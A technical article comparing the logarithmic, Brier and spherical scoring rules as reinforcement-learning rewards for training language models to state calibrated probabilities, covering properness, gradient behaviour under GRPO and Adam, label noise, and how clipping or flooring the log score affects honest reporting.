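# Bounded and unbounded scoring rules as reinforcement-learning rewards

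## Scoring rules, honest probabilities and reward

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists have long used scoring rules to grade forecasters. More recently, researchers have used them as the reward when they train language models to say how likely something is. The usual choices are the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores, all of which give the best average score to the honest probability. They differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. The penalty under the logarithmic score has no upper limit, while the Brier and spherical scores stay within a fixed range. Training systems often put a floor or a fixed range on their rewards, and if the logarithmic score is forced into those limits, the honest probability may no longer get the best average reward.

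A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and has to report a probability q. An obvious reward is q if it rains and 1 − q if it stays dry. Her expected reward is then 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which increases with q. Reporting 70% gives her 0.58 on average and reporting 100% gives her 0.70, so she does best to report that rain is certain, even though she doesn't believe it is.

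The standard scores use different payments:

| Score | If the event happens | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic (log) | ln q | ln(1 − q) |
| Brier | −(1 − q)² | −q² |
| Spherical | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) |

For the same forecaster, the expected scores come out as follows.

| Report q | Linear | Log | Brier | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.250 | 0.707 |
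| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.611 | −0.210 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.765 | −0.250 | 0.729 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −∞ | −0.300 | 0.700 |

Only the linear column keeps rising past 0.7.

### Strictly proper, weakly proper, improper

A forecaster reports a probability q for an event whose probability, given what the forecaster knows, is p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every p, the honest report q = p is the only one that maximises the expected score. It is weakly proper if the honest report always maximises the expected score but other reports can tie with it. It is improper if, for some p, a dishonest report has a higher expected score. These definitions follow *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which uses "proper" for both the strict and the weak case.

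The linear reward is improper. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that the best report under it is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below. A forecaster who maximises it reveals which outcome she thinks is more likely, but not by how much. Squaring the error makes the reward proper, and Buja and colleagues show that no other power of the distance between report and outcome does. If a forecaster believes the probability is 70%, her best report is 84% with an exponent of 1.5 and 60% with an exponent of 3.

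The zero-one score is weakly proper. It is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 from any report above 50%, so she has no reason to prefer reporting 70% to reporting 51% or 99%. The ordinary reward for training language models on questions with checkable answers, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, is also weakly proper if the model states a confidence along with its answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, classify it this way because the reward does not depend on the stated confidence.

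### What a confident mistake costs

The next table gives the score when an event happens after the forecaster called it unlikely.

| Probability stated | Log | Brier | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.25 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.81 | 0.110 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.980 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −0.998 | 0.001 |

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% and the event happens, the forecaster loses an additional 2.30 under the log score, 0.018 under the Brier score and 0.009 under the spherical score. Under the log score, the forecaster loses another 2.30 for each further tenfold reduction in the stated probability, and an infinite amount for stating zero. Training code therefore usually clips q, keeping it slightly away from 0 and 1, before taking the logarithm.

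These are penalties after the fact. The price of dishonesty in advance is the regret, the expected score that a forecaster gives up by reporting q instead of p. For the Brier score the regret is (q − p)², so saying 90% when p is 70% costs 0.04. For the log score it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the honest distribution and the reported one. The same misreport costs 0.154. The spherical regret has a geometric reading. Draw (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q) as arrows from the origin. The expected score is the length of the honest arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two, so a misreport costs whatever the angle takes away, here 0.033. Raw regrets from different scores are on different scales, so 0.154 against 0.04 does not by itself make the log score the stricter of the two. How regret varies along the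 probability range is more informative.

Regret measures how honestly a forecaster reports what they know, but a proper score also rewards knowing more. Suppose half of a set of questions have a 90% chance of "yes" and the other half have a 50% chance. An honest forecaster who cannot tell the halves apart says 70% for every question and averages −0.21 on the Brier score. An equally honest forecaster who can tell them apart averages −0.17. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include this distinction in their theory for *AlphaBet*, a system that trains a language model to search the news and then forecast. They split the shortfall from the best possible forecast into an information gap, which better searching can close, and a reporting gap, which is the regret defined above. One cannot tell from a rising reward alone which gap is shrinking.

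### The weight function

To compare the scores at a particular point in the range, differentiate the expected score with respect to the report. For the log score this gives

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)),

and for the Brier score it gives 2(p − q). Every smooth two-outcome proper score has a slope of the form w(q)(p − q), where the weight w(q) is never negative. The factor (p − q) always points from the report back towards the honest probability. The weight sets how steep the slope is. If w(q) is positive throughout the range, the score is strictly proper.

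| Score | w(q) | at q = 0.5 | at q = 0.1 | at q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 1 / (q(1 − q)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | (q² + (1 − q)²)^(−3/2) | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |

(Papers disagree about the Brier row by constant factors. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score, and Buja and colleagues list the weight as 1. None of this changes which report is best.)

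For a small misreport, the regret is about ½w(p)(q − p)². Reporting 51% when p is 50% gives a regret of 0.0002 under the log score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Reporting 2% when p is 1% gives a regret of 0.0031 under the log score and still 0.0001 under the Brier score. The spherical weight is largest in the middle, where the log weight is smallest, and falls by almost two thirds towards the ends.

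The geometric account of the weight w goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. For a strictly proper score, the expected score of an honest forecaster, G(p), is a strictly convex function of p. The tangent to this curve at the reported q has height at p = 1 equal to the payment if the event happens, and height at p = 0 equal to the payment if it does not. Its height at the true p is the expected score from reporting q. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents and touches each of them only once, so the expected score is highest when q equals the true p. The weight w is the second derivative of G. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version for any finite number of outcomes and extended the characterisation to general forecasts.

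In 1989, Mark Schervish gave the weight a second meaning, in terms of decisions. Someone acts whenever a forecast exceeds a threshold c, and loses c by acting needlessly or 1 − c by failing to act when needed. Each threshold alone gives a crude, weakly proper score. Adding these scores over all thresholds, weighted by w(c), produces the familiar proper scores. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives increasing weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which matter for rare disasters and near-certainties.

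This also explains why the Brier score has a floor and the log score does not. If the event happens, the penalty for having reported q is the integral of (1 − c)w(c) over thresholds from q to 1. For the Brier score that integral is (1 − q)², which never exceeds 1. For the log score it is −ln q, which grows without limit as q falls to 0. Buja and colleagues give the general condition that the penalty near 0 is unbounded if the total weight there is infinite. The log score therefore has no floor because it puts so much weight on extreme probabilities.

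### From score to reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use a very simple training set-up in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The prompt contains a yes-or-no question about a news event and summaries of articles published up to a cutoff date. In one example, the model forecasts whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026, using articles published up to January 15. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a number between 0 and 1. A separate resolver, which has no access to the forecast, uses later news to establish whether the event happened. The scoring rule computes the reward from the number and the outcome, so the reasoning is not scored directly.

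Other researchers apply the same idea to a model's own answers. The event is then "this answer is right", and q is the model's stated confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the log score to reward stated confidence in answers to trivia questions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model produce reasoning, answer and confidence in one text, and add a Brier score to the reward for a correct answer. The allowed confidence values are often coarse. *Rewarding Doubt*, for example, uses whole numbers from 0 to 10. This does little harm to the incentive, since Tan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the best report is then one of the two allowed values on either side of p.

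The reward depends on the text the model writes. A small change in the model's parameters changes the probabilities of writing "0.70" and "0.71", rather than moving the written number from one to the other. The standard training method for this case is the policy gradient. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule that maps a situation to the probabilities of possible actions, which here are texts. The training program samples some texts, computes their rewards, and shifts the parameters so that each text becomes more or less probable in proportion to its reward. It follows the average of R × ∇ ln π(text), where R is the reward and π(text) is the probability of that text under the model.

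Training on raw rewards is noisy. Log scores, for example, are never positive, so they would make every sampled forecast less probable, by different amounts. Training programs therefore subtract a baseline from each sample's reward, and the difference is called the sample's advantage. Training then makes samples with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline, which takes little extra computation.

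Here is one group of four forecasts under the log score, for a question where p is 0.7. The last column averages the scores for the two outcomes, with weights 0.7 and 0.3.

| Sampled forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | −0.23 | +0.77 | +0.07 |
| 0.70 | −0.07 | +0.48 | +0.09 |
| 0.80 | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 0.95 | +0.23 | −1.31 | −0.23 |

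Each question resolves only once. If the event happens, training makes a forecast of 0.95 more probable and 0.70 less probable, even when 0.70 is the honest forecast. The honest forecast scores higher only on average, over many questions that look alike to the model. Properness concerns that average, which a training run approximates with a limited number of questions and samples.

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean preserves the direction of the average update and only multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G for a group of size G, or seven eighths for a group of eight. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both omit this division because it can interfere with the incentive to report honestly.

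### Stated confidence and token probability

Ordinary language-model training already maximises a strictly proper score. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually follows. The supplement to *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) describes this as the log score applied to tokens. The score applies directly to the model's probability, not to a sampled report, and that probability is a smooth function of the parameters, so the score can be differentiated with respect to them. In a yes-or-no classifier with output q and outcome y, equal to 1 or 0, a single outcome moves q by a known amount and in a known direction, in proportion to (y − q)w(q), where the weight w(q) depends on the scoring rule. Under a policy gradient,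 the same outcome only makes the model more likely to write some numbers than others.

A forecasting language model therefore has two different kinds of probability. The stated confidence is the number it writes in the text, such as 0.7. A token probability is the model's chance of producing a given piece of text, and the model might write "0.7" on one run in five. A proper score on the stated confidence gives the model an incentive to report that number honestly, but no incentive to make its token probabilities match real-world frequencies.

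If an experimenter wants the token probabilities themselves to be honest, the ordinary 1-or-0 reward is a bad choice. Suppose a model picks among listed options and earns 1 for the right one. Its expected reward is the probability it puts on the right option, which is the linear reward from the rain example. *SanSi* (2026) explains that this expectation is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

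Subtracting the model's own probability from the reward fixes the problem. Let pₐ be the probability of option a, and let cₐ be 1 if a is right and 0 otherwise. The model samples an option a and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ. Option a comes up with probability pₐ, and pₐ∇ ln pₐ equals ∇pₐ, so the average update is the sum over options of (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ. This is half the gradient of the Brier score, so the policy gradient has the same average direction as direct supervised training. *Narrow Decision Models* concludes that reinforcement learning is the right tool when only the result of the chosen action is observed.

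Confidence stated after free-form reasoning is harder to supervise directly because we can observe whether an answer was right, but not p. Bani-Harouni and colleagues note that supervised training on stated numbers needs a constructed target, such as the model's past accuracy on similar questions, and that the trained confidence can be no better than that target. Training with a proper score as the reward requires only knowing whether each answer was right.

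### Expected calibration error

Most experiments report expected calibration error (ECE) alongside the scores. ECE groups forecasts into bins, usually ten, by stated probability. Each bin's gap is the absolute difference between its average stated probability and the fraction of its events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If the forecasts in one bin average 0.75 and 60% of those events happen, that bin has a gap of 0.15.

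A low ECE does not imply forecasting skill. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the questions resolved to "yes". A program that predicted 0.285 for every question would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of −0.204. The untrained model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had an ECE of 0.110 and a Brier score of −0.186. It was worse calibrated but forecast better, because its forecasts carried some information about individual questions.

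With that caveat, stated confidence and token probability can differ widely in ECE. Damani and colleagues took a model trained only for correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and used the average token probability of its answer as the confidence, which gave an ECE of 0.36. The confidence stated by their Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.03. They attribute the poor calibration of token probabilities to the reasoning that comes before the answer. The model has usually committed to an answer before it writes the answer out, so the final tokens get probabilities close to 1.

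Without such training, stated confidence has no advantage over token probabilities. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on trivia questions and found an ECE of 0.35 for stated confidence and 0.32 for token probabilities. Token probabilities were also much better at ranking answers, giving a right answer a higher value than a wrong one about 78% of the time, against 59% for stated confidence. So the model's token probabilities contained usable information about its errors that was missing from its stated confidence.

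## Gradients and reward variance under the log, Brier and spherical scores

An unbounded penalty affects training differently depending on whether the network computes the probability directly, as a classifier does, or writes it as text. A classifier's update depends on the slope of the score, while the score affects the update for a written forecast only through differences between the rewards of the sampled texts.

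### A probability computed by a sigmoid

A classifier's last layer produces an unrestricted number z, called the logit, and the sigmoid function q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 6.9 gives 99.9%. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. Since the expected score has slope w(q)(p − q) in q, where w is the weight function, its slope in z is

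w(q) · q(1 − q) · (p − q).

The log score's weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which cancels the sigmoid's factor and leaves a slope of p − q. The Brier score's slope is 2q(1 − q)(p − q), and the spherical score's is q(1 − q)(p − q) / (q² + (1 − q)²)^(3/2). Here are the three slopes for a coin flip, p = 0.5, at increasingly overconfident values of q.

| q | Log | Brier | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
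| 0.6 | −0.100 | −0.048 | −0.064 |
| 0.9 | −0.400 | −0.072 | −0.048 |
| 0.99 | −0.490 | −0.0097 | −0.0050 |
| 0.999 | −0.499 | −0.0010 | −0.0005 |

For a classifier that gives 99.9% probability to one side of a fair coin, the expected slope of the reward with respect to the logit is about 500 times as large under the log score as under the Brier score, and about 1,000 times as large as under the spherical score. If each training step moves the logit by its expected slope, the classifier takes about 10 steps to come down from 99.9% to 90% under the log score, about 1,000 under the Brier score and about 2,000 under the spherical score. About 900 of the Brier steps are needed to get from 99.9% to 99%.

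The cancellation depends on pairing the log score with a sigmoid. *Selective Matching Losses* (2025) shows that with a standard sigmoid, cross-entropy (the negative log score) has the same gradient as a "matching loss", a loss built to fit a particular output function. With some more elaborate output functions, the two gradients differ, and cross-entropy can be non-convex.

The same problem occurs on single outcomes. If the event happens, the log slope in z is 1 − q, which is largest when the classifier was most wrong. The Brier slope is 2q(1 − q)², which peaks at q = 1/3 and shrinks towards zero as q falls below that. At q = 0.001, the log slope is 0.999 and the Brier slope is 0.002. The Brier penalty is therefore not convex in z, and *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives this as a reason not to train logistic regression on squared error.

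A large gradient helps only if it points in the right direction, and a confident classifier gets as large a gradient from a single freak outcome as from a real mistake. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a small model that returns a probability for each option in a decision and is trained on a weighted mixture of cross-entropy and the Brier score. Its stated reason for favoring the Brier score is that the score "does not pay unboundedly for rare confident errors". The mixture doesn't quite have that property, because the log score's penalty is still unbounded after it is multiplied by its weight λ. The log part does keep the logit slope at least λ times as large as the log score's slope, so the classifier can still recover after giving 99.9% to a wrong answer.

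### A probability written as text

When the model writes its confidence, the update differentiates only the log-probability of the report and uses the sampled rewards as constants, as Ye and colleagues state in their proof about group means. The slopes in the table above therefore do not enter the update. If the model writes 0.999 in all eight samples of a group, every advantage is zero, whatever the score or outcome, so even the log score cannot correct a model that always writes 0.999.

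Suppose seven samples give a probability of 0.95, one gives 0.999, and the event does not happen. The log rewards are ln 0.05 = −2.996 for the seven and ln 0.001 = −6.908 for the one. Their mean is −3.485, so the advantages are +0.489 and −3.423. The next table adds the Brier and spherical scores, and the case where the event happens.

| Score | 0.95, event fails | 0.999, event fails | 0.95, event happens | 0.999, event happens |
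| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | +0.489 | −3.42 | −0.0063 | +0.0440 |
| Brier | +0.0119 | −0.0836 | −0.0003 | +0.0022 |
| Spherical | +0.0064 | −0.0451 | −0.0002 | +0.0012 |

(Some programs use the mean of the other seven samples as the baseline. That multiplies every advantage by the same factor, here 8/7, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.)

On the failed event, the log advantage of the outlier is 41 times the Brier advantage and 76 times the spherical one. These ratios vary from case to case. If the forecast is 0.6 in four samples and 0.7 in four others, and the event happens, the advantages are ±0.077 under the log score, ±0.035 under the Brier score and ±0.044 under the spherical score, so the log advantage is only about twice as large as the other two.

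The scores also differ in a way that rescaling can't remove. Compared with a forecast of 0.95, a forecast of 0.999 loses as much log score from one failure as it gains from 78 successes. The equivalent number of successes is 38 under the Brier score and 37 under the spherical score. The expected log score is therefore higher for 0.999 than for 0.95 only if the event's true probability is above 98.7%, while the threshold for the bounded scores is about 97.4%. The honest report has the highest expected score under all three rules, but the order of two dishonest reports can depend on the rule. This matters because much of a training run with eight samples per question consists of choosing between dishonest reports.

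### What the optimizer does with the difference in scale

In plain gradient descent, the update is proportional to the advantage, so multiplying all rewards by 41 is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 41. Turtel and colleagues used one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for every score and did not rescale the rewards. They note that their results compare the scores under a common setup rather than at each score's best settings. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescaled their log reward to run from −1 to 1, and for questions with several answers they then multiplied it by 5 to increase its spread.

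Adaptive optimizers such as Adam remove the difference in average gradient size between the scores, but not the unevenness of the log score's gradients. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every reward were 41 times larger, the update would hardly change. A rare spike still has a large effect. With Adam's customary decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a single gradient forty times the usual size is spread over the next few dozen updates, which together move the parameter about 25 times as far as a usual gradient would. The spike also inflates the running average of squares, so ordinary updates are at first almost 40% smaller and take a thousand or more steps to recover.

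Gradient-norm clipping, also a common safeguard, shortens the gradient of a whole batch whenever its length exceeds a limit. (It is unrelated to clipping the report.) This limits spikes, but under the log score those spikes are part of the incentive for honesty. In the group above, if the true probability is 95%, the seven samples are honest. The 0.999 forecast has an advantage of +0.044 on 95% of such questions and −3.42 on the other 5%, an average of −0.129, so training makes it rarer. If clipping cuts the updates on failed events to a tenth and leaves the rest unchanged, the average becomes +0.025 and training makes the overconfident forecast more common. The sign flips once clipping cuts those updates to less than about a quarter of their original size. Real batches mix many questions, which weakens the effect, but it should still favour overconfidence. The bounded scores produce smaller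 spikes for clipping to shorten. On a failed event, the outlier's Brier advantage of −0.084 is 2.4 times the ±0.035 from the ordinary disagreement between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 44 times under the log score.

Dividing each group's advantages by their standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would give the outlier an advantage of −2.65 under all three scores, but it would sometimes make the best report differ from the honest one.

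The scale of the reward also matters when it is combined with another training signal. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes Laya, a system trained simultaneously on cross-entropy and a policy gradient whose reward includes the log and spherical scores. The policy gradient compares randomly perturbed versions of the model's output. The perturbations shrink to a quarter of their initial size during training, and the reward differences shrink with them. Because the program divides by the standard deviation of those differences, the noisy reward part of the update grows as the perturbations shrink and gradually outweighs cross-entropy, which keeps a fixed weight.

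### How much an honest forecaster's reward varies

An honest forecaster's reward takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Its variance is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two values. Under the log score the difference is ln p − ln(1 − p), so the variance is

p(1 − p) ln²(p/(1 − p)).

Under the Brier score, the difference in reward between the two outcomes is 2p − 1, and the reward variance is p(1 − p)(2p − 1)². The spherical variance is the Brier variance divided by p² + (1 − p)².

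| p | Log | Brier | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.151 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.434 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| 0.99 | 0.209 | 0.0095 | 0.0097 |
| 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The log variance is larger everywhere except at 50%, but it never exceeds 0.44. It reaches that peak when p is about 92% or 8%, then falls toward zero as p approaches 100% or 0%, because surprises become rare faster than the squared penalty grows. An honest forecaster gets a log score of −6.9 or worse on at most one question in a thousand, since that score requires an outcome the forecaster gave a probability of 0.1% or less.

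Extreme rewards are therefore mostly a sign of problems with the forecasts or the labels. If the report q differs from p, the variance of the log reward is p(1 − p) ln²(q/(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. Reports usually do differ from p at the start of training. The untrained Llama 3 model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested got 63% of its trivia answers right, but mostly gave its confidence as 8 or more out of 10. If a model with that accuracy always said 10, which the program clips to 0.999 before scoring, its log reward would have a variance of 11.1. Once the model learned to say 63%, the variance would fall to 0.066. Under the Brier score, the same improvement would reduce the variance from 0.23 to 0.016.

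Not all of this variance reaches the parameters. In GRPO, the samples in a group share one question and one outcome, so subtracting the group mean removes most of the variance due to luck. If eight samples all give a probability of 0.9, each has zero advantage whether or not the event happens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Bani-Harouni and colleagues used, removes less of this variance. As *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it, standard PPO estimates advantages with a second, learned model that predicts the reward. That model can learn that confident answers are risky, but it cannot predict which ones are wrong, so most of the variance due to luck remains.

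### Wrong labels

Suppose a random 1% of the outcome labels are wrong, and a forecaster reports 99.99% for events that have that probability. The forecaster's average log score is −0.001 with perfect labels and −0.093 with the noisy ones, about ninety times worse. Almost all of the loss comes from wrong labels that give a score of −9.21 each.

The labels now record the event 98.99% of the time, so the forecaster can raise its average log score by 0.037, to −0.056, by reporting that figure instead. The same hedge gains 0.0001 under the Brier score and about 0.00005 under the spherical score. The best report is the same under every strictly proper score, because each rewards matching the frequency of the labels rather than the true probability of the event. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the best report is η + (1 − 2η)p, which stays between 1% and 99% when the noise is 1%. A bounded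 score weakens the gradient towards this report. For a sigmoid classifier at 99.99%, the gradient is 5,000 times smaller under the Brier score than under the log score, which helps preserve the 99.99% forecast whether or not it is justified.

Automatic labels could plausibly be wrong one per cent of the time. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a trivia answer as right if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by the F1 score, exceeds 0.5. Under that rule, "It is the city of Paris" would count as wrong if the reference were "Paris", and "King Charles II" would count as right if the reference were "King Charles I". Turtel and colleagues exclude questions whose outcome they cannot settle unambiguously, which should remove some errors of this kind.

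*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) raises a similar worry about people. It speculates that trainees who lose huge numbers of points a few times under a log score may become too afraid to make any high-confidence forecasts.

### Evidence of instability

Direct measurements of gradient norms and reward variance are hard to find. Neither Turtel and colleagues nor Bani-Harouni and colleagues report them, so we can't tell from their runs whether the log score made training less stable. Both groups trained successfully with the log score, but both clipped the reported probability.

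The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which studies a different task. It trains a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to play games and carry out simulated robot tasks, with an extra reward for working out which action caused an observed change. The model rates each possible action from −5 to 5. In one version, the ratings are converted into probabilities, and the reward is the log-probability of the true action minus that of a random guess. With four actions, a confident right answer earns about +1.4, and giving the true action a probability of 0.1% earns about −5.5. On the game FrozenLake, this version reached a success rate of about 0.53. A bounded reward, which compares the true action's rating with that of the highest-rated alternative, gave the fastest convergence and the highest success rate. *Beyond Prediction* attributes the gap to high variance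 and says that the large penalties "destabilize training". It adds that giving the extra reward a weight small enough to contain the penalties makes the positive rewards negligible.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle much about forecasting. The bounded alternative was not a Brier or spherical score, so the two rewards differed in more than boundedness. The log reward also had a floor in this experiment, because ratings were confined to between −5 and 5, which kept it from falling below about −9.7. If the penalties were to blame, it was because they were large and lopsided, not because they were unbounded.

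*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) offers another explanation for unstable reinforcement learning in language models. It traces gradient fluctuations and training collapse to the standard clipped objective, which is not convex in the model's logits. This argument doesn't favour the log score for written confidences, even though the log score is well behaved in the logit of a sigmoid classifier. With written confidences, the score is a constant in the update, so it is not differentiated with respect to the logits.

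### Outputs without a readable forecast

When the model produces no usable number, the program still has to assign a reward. With a bounded score, it can use any reward below that of the worst possible forecast, but if the score is unbounded, any finite penalty is milder than the score of some valid forecast. For instance, a penalty of −8 is milder than the log score of a forecast that gave 0.03% to what happened.

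Suppose an unreadable output gets a reward of −3 under the log score. An honest forecaster has no reason to produce one, because its expected score on a yes-or-no question is never below −0.69. An overconfident forecaster may. If a model says 0.999 on questions that are really coin flips, its forecasts average −3.45, so it gains by writing nonsense. In a group with seven forecasts of 0.999 and one unreadable output, the unreadable output has an advantage of +3.42 if the event fails to happen and −2.62 if it happens. The average is +0.40, so training makes unreadable outputs more common. The model would score far better by saying 50%, but if none of its samples are close to that, the update includes no reward for such a forecast.

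Turtel and colleagues set the reward for an unreadable output to −8 under the log score, −1 under the Brier score and 0 under the spherical score. They also clip every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst valid log score is −6.9, well above −8. Without clipping, a valid forecast could score below −8, because the log score has no lower bound. Under the Brier and spherical scores, the worst valid rewards are −0.998 and 0.001, so an unreadable output scores only about 0.002 and 0.001 lower than the worst forecast.

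Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a penalty of −3 for invalid forecasts, on a scale where the worst valid forecast earns −1. In their runs on questions with several answers, they multiplied the reward by 5, so the worst valid forecast would earn −5. If the penalty for invalid forecasts stayed at −3 in those runs, it was milder than the penalty for a confident mistake.

Turtel and colleagues point out that penalties suited to each score's range still affect the update differently. If seven samples forecast 0.7, an eighth is unreadable and the event happens, the unreadable sample has an advantage of −6.69 under the log score and −0.80 under each of the others. This is 87 times as large as the advantage from an ordinary disagreement between 0.6 and 0.7 under the log score, 23 times under the Brier score and 18 times under the spherical score. Training on the log score therefore puts relatively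 more weight on formatting. This probably made little difference here, because at most 0.27% of the outputs on the test questions were unreadable with any of the scores.

Ye and colleagues instead add a separate formatting term to the score. The term is zero for a fully valid output and negative otherwise, with partial credit for checks such as whether the stated probabilities add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. They prove that this term doesn't change the best forecasting policy, provided that some policy can both forecast optimally and pass every check. The proof covers where training should end up, but not an overconfident model early in training, which can still lose less reward by giving an unreadable answer than a readable one.

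## What clipping does to the logarithmic score

A training program that uses the log score has to limit its infinite penalties. Turtel and colleagues, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all do this with the constant ε = 0.001, which makes the worst log score about −6.91. The first two groups apply the constant to the forecast, while Ye and colleagues apply it to the probability that the forecast gave to the realised outcome. Where the constant is applied determines whether the honest report is still the best one.

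"Clipping" a log reward can mean any of these operations:

- Clipping the report moves q to the nearest value between ε and 1 − ε and scores that value.
- Flooring the score leaves q alone and replaces any score below −M with −M. This is the same as raising the probability of the realised outcome to ε = e^(−M) whenever it is lower.
- Mixing the report replaces q with ε + (1 − 2ε)q, a weighted average of q and 50%, and scores that.

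The next table gives the expected log score for a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance. Here ε is 0.05, which puts the floor at about −3.

| Report q | Report clipped | Score floored | Report mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.346 | −0.300 | −0.346 |
| 0.02 | −0.346 | −0.318 | −0.332 |
| 0.05 | −0.346 | −0.346 | −0.325 |
| 0.10 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.332 |
| 0.20 | −0.362 | −0.362 | −0.382 |

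The forecaster does best to say 10% if the program clips her report, 0% if it floors her score, and 5.6% if it mixes her report.

### Clipping the report keeps honesty optimal

Let c be the clipped report. The expected score is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and its slope in c is (p − c) / (c(1 − c)), as for the ordinary log score. If p lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε, the expected score rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards. Only a report of p gives c = p, so the honest report is the only one that maximizes the expected score.

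If p is at or below ε, the slope is negative for every c above ε, so the best available c is ε. Every report from 0 to ε, including the honest one, is clipped to ε. The same argument applies at the upper bound. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.02% loses nothing by reporting it, but would get the same score for reporting 0 or 0.1%. The clipped score is therefore strictly proper inside the range and weakly proper outside it. The proof uses only the sign of the slope, so it covers every smooth score with a positive weight function.

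Clipping also greatly reduces the penalty for some dishonest reports. If p is 1% and the forecaster reports 0, the expected loss is infinite under the pure log score, but with ε = 0.001 the regret is 0.014. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their limit penalises overconfidence about unlikely events less than the unclipped score would. Even with the limit, overconfidence does not improve the expected score.

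### Flooring the score makes it improper

Ye and colleagues prove with a short counterexample that the floored score is improper. Suppose ε = 0.001 and an event has probability δ = 0.0005. If the event happens, the honest report and a report of 0 both score the floor value, −6.91. If it doesn't, the honest report scores ln 0.9995, or about −0.0005, while a report of 0 scores 0. Reporting 0 therefore never scores worse than the honest report, and its expected advantage is −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), which is positive for every δ between 0 and ε.

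Clipping the report avoids this because a report of 0 is scored as 0.001 whether or not the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the report earns ln 0.999 instead of the full score of 0 it would earn under the floor, which only limits the penalty when the event does happen.

Ye and colleagues therefore guarantee honest reporting only under the Brier score and the ideal log score. They train their main system on the Brier score, which needs no floor, and use the floored log score only in a side experiment on reward normalisation.

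The counterexample covers only probabilities below ε, but the damage reaches further. For p between ε and one half, the honest report scores −H(p) on average, where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

is the entropy in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A report of 0 scores −M if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is −pM. Reporting 0 beats honesty when

H(p)/p > M = ln(1/ε).

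No dishonest report other than 0 needs checking. Between ε and 1 − ε, the score is the ordinary log score, so p is the best report. Below ε, the score for a non-event rises as q falls, so 0 is best. Above 1 − ε, 1 is best, but it does no better than 0 when p is at most one half.

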